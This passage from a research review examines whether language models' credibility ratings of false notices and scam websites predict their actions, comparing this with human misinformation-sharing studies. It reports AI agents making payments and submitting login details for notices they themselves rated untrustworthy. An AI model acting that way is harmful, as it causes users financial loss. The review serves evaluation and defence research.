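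On 200 false claims that were not in the training data, the average rejection rate rose from 45.8% to 76.0%. Accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, rose from 40.1% to 52.5%. Scores on the knowledge test MMLU fell by only half a point. Raza and colleagues also varied the share of false claims used to train one model, Mistral 7B.

| Share of false claims in training | False claims rejected | TruthfulQA | MMLU |
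|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 47.5% | 42.3% | 58.4% |
| 2% | 64.5% | 47.8% | 58.2% |
| 5% | 79.0% | 55.8% | 57.9% |
| 10% | 83.5% | 57.2% | 57.1% |
| 20% | 85.0% | 56.8% | 55.2% |

Raza and colleagues didn't measure whether the models still accepted true claims. A higher threshold for accepting claims could alone explain the average rise in rejections. If the original models accepted 80% of true claims, a shift large enough to explain this rise would lower that to about 51%. The training makes such a shift quite likely, because every claim that came with a verdict was false, so a model could learn to answer "this is false" to any claim. Raza and colleagues write that the method trains response behaviour rather than true–false classification.

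Raza and colleagues also trained a model on health misinformation alone. It rejected 84.2% of new false health claims, 61.8% of false political claims and 68.5% of false scientific ones. They take this as a sign that the model learned general patterns of misinformation, such as false presuppositions and invented citations. But a model that had become more likely to reject any claim, true or false, would also reject more false claims on topics it had not trained on.

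The TruthfulQA results are better evidence of discernment, at least if the models had to choose a true answer from several options, because doubting every option wouldn't help them choose. But many of the right answers contradict popular beliefs, so a model could score higher by learning to contradict them. In the table, raising the share of false claims from 10% to 20% increased rejections slightly while both other scores fell, which fits growing suspicion better than growing knowledge. The study also compared the immunised models only with the originals, not with models trained on the 30,609 ordinary questions alone, so training on those questions may have contributed to the gains.

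Raza and colleagues warn that a model with too much training on health misinformation might refuse to discuss vaccines at all, and they leave the trade-off to future work. They could do a first check with little effort, because LIAR, the collection that supplied their political falsehoods, also includes statements fact-checkers rated true. They could test the original and immunised models on both the true and the false statements.

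## Whether a model's credibility ratings predict what it does

Many language models now fill in forms, make payments and send messages for their users. A false notice can therefore do harm if a model acts on it, even if the user never reads it closely. Discernment tests would help to prevent this if models that rate a notice as untrustworthy also decline to act on it. Whether they do is a question of predictive validity, the psychologists' term for how well test scores predict behaviour outside the test.

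In *Beyond Belief* (October 2026), Kanaan and colleagues tested whether a model's credibility ratings predict its actions by recording its rating of a notice and then its action on the same notice. They also measured discernment and response bias separately, and tried warnings and prebunks like those psychologists use with people.

### Ratings of stories that were mostly true

In the first part of the study, three models rated credibility from 1 to 7 for 250 of the supposedly misleading AI-written stories and 250 pieces of genuine guidance from public agencies. Kanaan and colleagues repeated the test with different messages in the prompt. The table shows the AUC, with the change in threshold (c) in brackets. A positive change means the model was more sceptical.

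| Message in the prompt | Gemma-2-27B | Llama-3.1-8B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | .755 | .672 | .726 |
| Warning | .816 (+0.09) | .713 (+0.14) | .750 (+0.35) |
| Instruction to be sceptical | .789 (0.00) | .672 (−0.04) | .821 (+1.36) |
| AI-written examples | .683 (+0.12) | .674 (+0.31) | .759 (+0.38) |
| Fact-checked examples | .827 (−0.02) | .675 (−0.28) | .707 (+0.04) |
| Unrelated message | .679 (+0.14) | .671 (+0.28) | .710 (+0.37) |

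In Llama and GPT-OSS-20B, several messages raised the threshold by 0.28 to 0.38 while the AUC stayed within about .035 of its starting value. The unrelated message raised the threshold about as much as the AI-written examples did. Adding any text to the prompt may therefore cause much of the increased suspicion. Gemma's AUC, however, rose with the warning and the fact-checked examples and fell with the AI-written ones.

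These AUCs don't measure discernment, however, because the human check of 150 stories found none that was verifiably false. It found 114 true and 36 unverifiable or misleading. A perfect judge that gave the top rating to everything true and the bottom rating to those 36 would have an AUC of .62. It would rate a random story below a random genuine item 24% of the time and tie them the other 76%, and ties count as half (.24 + .76/2 = .62).

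All three models scored higher than this without any message, though Llama's score was only slightly higher. They must have separated the two groups partly by something other than truth, and style is a likely candidate. In a separate comparison, two models often used vague phrases such as "many residents" when asked to write misinformation but never when asked to write neutral text. A message that raises the AUC may therefore just make a model more suspicious of true stories written in that style.

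### Acting on notices the model distrusts

The stories almost never contained instructions for the reader, so Kanaan and colleagues created 196 false notices for the behavioural test. Of these, 79 were requests for payments or login details, and 117 contained false logistical information such as dates, places or procedures. Each had a genuine counterpart from the same invented organisation. Two people checked 50 of the false notices and judged 48 to be false.

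Each trial was a single conversation. The model first rated the notice from 1 to 7. The user then asked it to do what the notice required, such as submitting a form with an account number and a one-time code. The model had four simulated tools, for submitting forms, sending payments, messaging contacts and adding calendar events. An action counted as harmful only if the model filled in the details that would cause the loss.

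| Model | Harmful, no rating asked | Harmful, after rating | Harmful, when rated 1–3 | Harmful, with warning | Legitimate, after rating | Legitimate, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98% | 75% | 63% | 53% | 96% | 78% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 91% | 83% | 73% | 79% | 99% | 97% |
| Qwen3-14B | 99% | 99% | 99% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 97% | 72% | 67% | 52% | 99% | 92% |
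| Gemini-3.6-Flash | 48% | 29% | 27% | 7% | 89% | 48% |

The models acted on 27% to 99% of the notices they had rated 3 or lower. Gemini refused every request for payments or login details, but it acted on 48% of the false logistics notices even though it gave them an average rating of 1.70, close to the bottom of the scale.

In four of the five models, each extra rating point multiplied the odds of acting by between 2.3 and 16.9. But this association could largely reflect the difference between the two types of notice. Among logistics notices alone, ratings didn't significantly predict action in any of the four open models. Those models acted on at least 93% of the logistics notices, which left little variation to predict.

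An experiment gives better evidence on whether low ratings prevent action. Kanaan and colleagues had GPT-4o add typical signs of a scam, such as spelling mistakes and urgent wording, to 395 false messages without changing the request. The average rating fell by 0.96 points. If ratings controlled actions, even the weakest of the odds ratios between ratings and actions would imply that a model acting on 75% of messages would then act on about 57%. Harmful actions fell by only 4.8 percentage points.

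### How asking for a rating changes behaviour

When Kanaan and colleagues left out the rating question, harmful actions rose by 15 percentage points on average. The increase was 27 points for notices about payments and login details, and 7 points for notices about logistics. Gemma-2-27B acted on 72% of the false notices after rating them, and on 97% when it wasn't asked to rate them. Asking for a rating therefore changes the behaviour that the rating is supposed to predict. Users rarely ask an assistant to rate a message before acting on it, so a test that always asks for a rating will underestimate the harm.

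Asking for a credibility rating first also seems to make models more selective, not just less active. A further test gave Llama and Gemma-2-9B 204 real-world attacks, drawn from fact-checked claims and scam text messages, and 203 genuine requests. Asking for a rating first reduced the share of attacks that Llama acted on from 92.2% to 77.5%, and Gemma's share from 93.6% to 86.8%. Both models still carried out 97.5% of the genuine requests. If acting on a genuine request counts as a hit and acting on an attack as a false alarm, d' rose from about 0.5 to 1.2 for Llama and from 0.4 to 0.8 for Gemma. These values are rough because the hit rates are so close to 100%.

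Asking for a rating first can also make a defence look better than it is. Kanaan and colleagues trained Llama to refuse false notices. The trained model acted on 27% of the real attacks when it had to rate them first, but on 71% when it didn't.

Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, found a related problem: a model's questionnaire answers can predict its behaviour less well when the task comes in a new conversation. Eleven models answered questions about their attitudes and intentions, then did a task in either the same conversation or a new one. For sycophancy, intentions correlated with behaviour at .47 in the same conversation and −.07 in separate ones. For honesty, which the study measured by how well models adjusted their confidence, the correlation fell only from .67 to .53. Kocielnik and colleagues recommend separate conversations for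 tests meant to predict how a model will behave in use. A discernment test could have a model rate a notice in one conversation and do the task in another.

### Warnings and prebunks in the prompt

Kanaan and colleagues warned models that fraud often involves urgent deadlines, account verification and fee payments, and told them to verify such claims through an independent official channel before acting. Compared with an unrelated message, this warning significantly reduced harmful actions, by 8 to 21 points, in every model except Qwen3-14B.

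It also reduced legitimate actions, most of all in Gemini, where they fell from 89% to 48%. The next table converts the rates into d' and c, counting action on a genuine notice as a hit. The table omits Qwen3-14B because it acted on almost everything.

| Model | d', no warning | d', warning | c, no warning | c, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.08 | 0.70 | −1.21 | −0.42 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1.37 | 1.07 | −1.64 | −1.34 |
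| Gemma-2-27B | 1.74 | 1.36 | −1.45 | −0.73 |
| Gemini-3.6-Flash | 1.78 | 1.43 | −0.34 | +0.76 |

The warning raised the threshold for acting in all four models, and none became more selective. If anything, d' fell, although no single fall is statistically clear, and a change in threshold could lower d' by itself if the spreads are unequal. Yet the models' ratings of the same notices improved, with AUC rising by .02 to .20 after the warning or a prebunk. A tester who looked only at the ratings would have concluded that the warning made the models better judges, and missed that Gemini failed to carry out half of the genuine requests with the warning.

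The wording of the warning may explain much of this loss. None of the four tools let a model check anything with an official source, so the only way to follow the advice was not to act. A model that could look up the organisation might have acted on more of the genuine requests.

The prebunks added a weakened example of a false message and an explanation of what was wrong with it, an idea borrowed from work on inoculating people against misinformation. Neither of the two prebunks in the main test reduced harmful actions more than the plain warning did in any model. Reminding a model of its own rating worked about as well as the warning on average, and much better in Gemma-2-9B, where harmful actions fell from 83% to 56%. At least in that model, part of the gap between rating and action seems to arise because the model doesn't use the rating it has already given.

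In an earlier, smaller test, ratings and actions moved in opposite directions. Gemma-2-27B received 20 false notices, and human graders judged whether its replies acted on them. With a prebunk, its average credibility rating for the notices rose slightly, from 3.95 to 4.05, while the number it acted on fell from 14 to 8.

These costs were visible only because the test included genuine notices. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) acknowledges that its own test could not show such costs. In that test, four briefings all lowered 100 simulated people's belief in 2,000 AI-generated false claims.

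### Whether acting means believing

A model that submits a form may just be doing what its user told it to. To test this, Kanaan and colleagues had the user forward the message with the necessary details and ask the model to handle it however it thought best. Harmful actions fell to 54% of their previous level, and Gemini's fell from 28% to 1%. The models acted on 27% of messages rated 3 or lower, down from 67%. Obedience therefore explains a large part of the gap, but not all. Legitimate actions fell by a similar proportion, so the models again acted less often without becoming more selective.

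The scoring also ignored anything the model said alongside its action, so a model that made the payment with a clear warning to the user received the same score as one that made it without comment. The warning comes too late for a payment, but it might prevent the harm from a calendar entry.

Acting on a doubtful notice can also be reasonable. Suppose a model thinks there is a 20% chance that an event has moved to a new venue. Adding the new venue to the user's calendar makes sense if missing a real change would be more than four times as bad as recording a false one. A credibility rating expresses only how likely the notice seems to be true, while the decision to act also depends on how bad each mistake would be, so we should expect some gap between ratings and actions.

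Many of the logistics notices concerned invented organisations, so the model could not use its knowledge of the world to check claims such as a change in an office's opening hours. It had to rely on how the notice sounded and what it asked for, which could differ between the false and genuine versions. In one of Kanaan and colleagues' training pairs, the false notice sets a deadline of 5 p.m. that day for a financial aid application, while the genuine one announces registration for a volunteer fair. A model that distrusts urgent, demanding requests would separate these two without judging whether either is true. A genuine notice about a financial aid deadline would be a harder and fairer control.

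These objections weaken the claim that the models were deceived, but the models' credibility ratings still predicted their actions poorly, whatever their reasons for acting.

### Newer models on scam websites

Four of the five models in the study are open, have 27 billion parameters or fewer, and were released in 2024 or 2025. The fifth, Gemini-3.6-Flash, is a recent commercial model and was by far the most careful.

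Earlier work found a gap between recognising a risk and avoiding it. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, tested models from 2023 to early 2025 on 328 risky situations. The models recognised over 98% of the risks in abstract descriptions and 60–88% in detailed records of an agent's actions, but they acted safely only 5–26% of the time. These numbers exaggerate the gap. Every situation was risky, so a model could pass both recognition tests by always answering "yes". The situations also came from records in which agents had already done something dangerous, which made safe behaviour less likely.

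In *ScamWorld*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence on current models. They rebuilt 363 reported scam websites and added 53 legitimate ones. Six models, including Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, browsed the sites for ordinary tasks such as buying a product or booking a rental. In separate conversations, the same models classified each site as a scam or not.

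When asked directly, the models identified 97% of the scam sites and wrongly flagged at most 9% of the legitimate ones. While doing tasks, they fell for 11% to 35% of the scams, depending on the model, even though they could identify 95% of the sites that had deceived them. The ratings and the tasks took place in separate conversations, so rating a site first could not have caused the gap.

In 45% of the cases where a model was deceived, it had mentioned a specific risk before going ahead. One model noted that a site was charging 200 roubles to release a payout of 100, but still paid. Models that proceeded after expressing a concern most often gave the user's request as their reason, although this may not have been the real cause. The models completed 28% of scams that asked for payments but only 2% of those that asked for login details, card details or access to a cryptocurrency wallet.

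The deception rates alone don't show which models are better judges. GPT-5.6 Luna fell for 11% of the scams and completed 94% of the legitimate tasks, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell for 35% and completed all the legitimate tasks. With the usual correction for perfect scores, both have a d' of about 2.7. Their thresholds are very different, at about −0.15 for Luna and −0.98 for DeepSeek, so DeepSeek's higher deception rate may come mostly from its greater readiness to act. (The comparison is rough, because there were only 53 legitimate sites and Luna left some scam tasks unfinished for reasons other than suspicion.)

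A one-sentence warning worked much better here than in the study by Kanaan and colleagues. It told three of the models that some websites may be scams and that they should check before paying or sharing details. Deception fell by 24 points, while the number of legitimate tasks completed fell only from all 159 to 154. The most likely explanation is that the models had something to check. Wu and colleagues made sure that every scam site showed a clear sign of fraud before the final step, whereas many of the false notices in Kanaan and colleagues' study contained no such sign. The warning might therefore work less well on real scams that hide the problem until after payment.

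The gap also appears outside fraud. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models navigate simple grid worlds described in text. The models often represented the state of the world and the value of different moves more reliably than their behaviour suggested.

### The gap between accuracy and sharing in people

People also act on claims in ways that don't match their judgement of them. In *Fighting COVID-19 Misinformation on Social Media*, Pennycook, McPhetres and colleagues (2020) showed 853 Americans 15 true and 15 false headlines about COVID-19. Half the participants, chosen at random, said whether each headline was accurate, and the rest said whether they would consider sharing it. A headline's truth substantially affected accuracy judgements (Cohen's d = 0.66) but only slightly affected willingness to share (d = 0.12).

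Part of this gap comes from how the questions were worded. Participants were asked to judge accuracy "to the best of your knowledge" but only whether they would "consider" sharing. *Question framing affects accurate-inaccurate discrimination in responses to sharing questions* (Bell and Buchner, 2024) used the same wording for both, and the gap became smaller but remained. Comparing a model's ratings with its actions needs similar care, because a request to rate a notice and an instruction to make a payment differ in much more than whether they concern belief or behaviour.

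Thinking about accuracy changes what people share, much as the rating question changes what models do. In a second experiment by Pennycook and colleagues, judging the accuracy of one unrelated headline at the start nearly tripled the difference between participants' willingness to share true and false headlines. Pennycook and Rand (2022) combined 20 of their group's experiments, with 26,863 people, in *Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach for reducing the spread*. On a scale from 0 to 1, accuracy prompts lowered willingness to share false headlines from 0.34 to 0.31 and left willingness to share true ones almost unchanged. Llama and Gemma-2-9B showed the same pattern on the real attacks, taking fewer harmful actions and no fewer legitimate ones. But in one experiment in *Self-certification*, an accuracy prompt didn't change how well people's sharing separated true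 posts from false ones.

The causes probably differ between people and models. Pennycook and colleagues think that people often share falsehoods because they are attending to other things, such as how their friends will react. *Nudging Social Media toward Accuracy* reports that a headline's fit with people's politics predicts sharing much better than its truth does. A model in these experiments has no friends whose reactions it must consider, but it is responding to a user's request. Inattention is also a less natural explanation when the model has just rated the same notice as untrustworthy, although the effect of reminding it of the rating suggests something similar to inattention.

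Researchers who study people usually put the two questions to different participants so that one question doesn't influence the answer to the other. *Hedging, ambiguity, and the rejection of misinformation*, a study of Chinese readers, instead asked each participant whether a claim was true and then whether they would share it. Participants were more willing to share the false claims they had misjudged, but according to the paper, judging first may have made them pay more attention to accuracy. With different participants for each question, researchers can compare only averages, but a tester can ask a model both questions about the same notice in separate conversations and compare the two answers.
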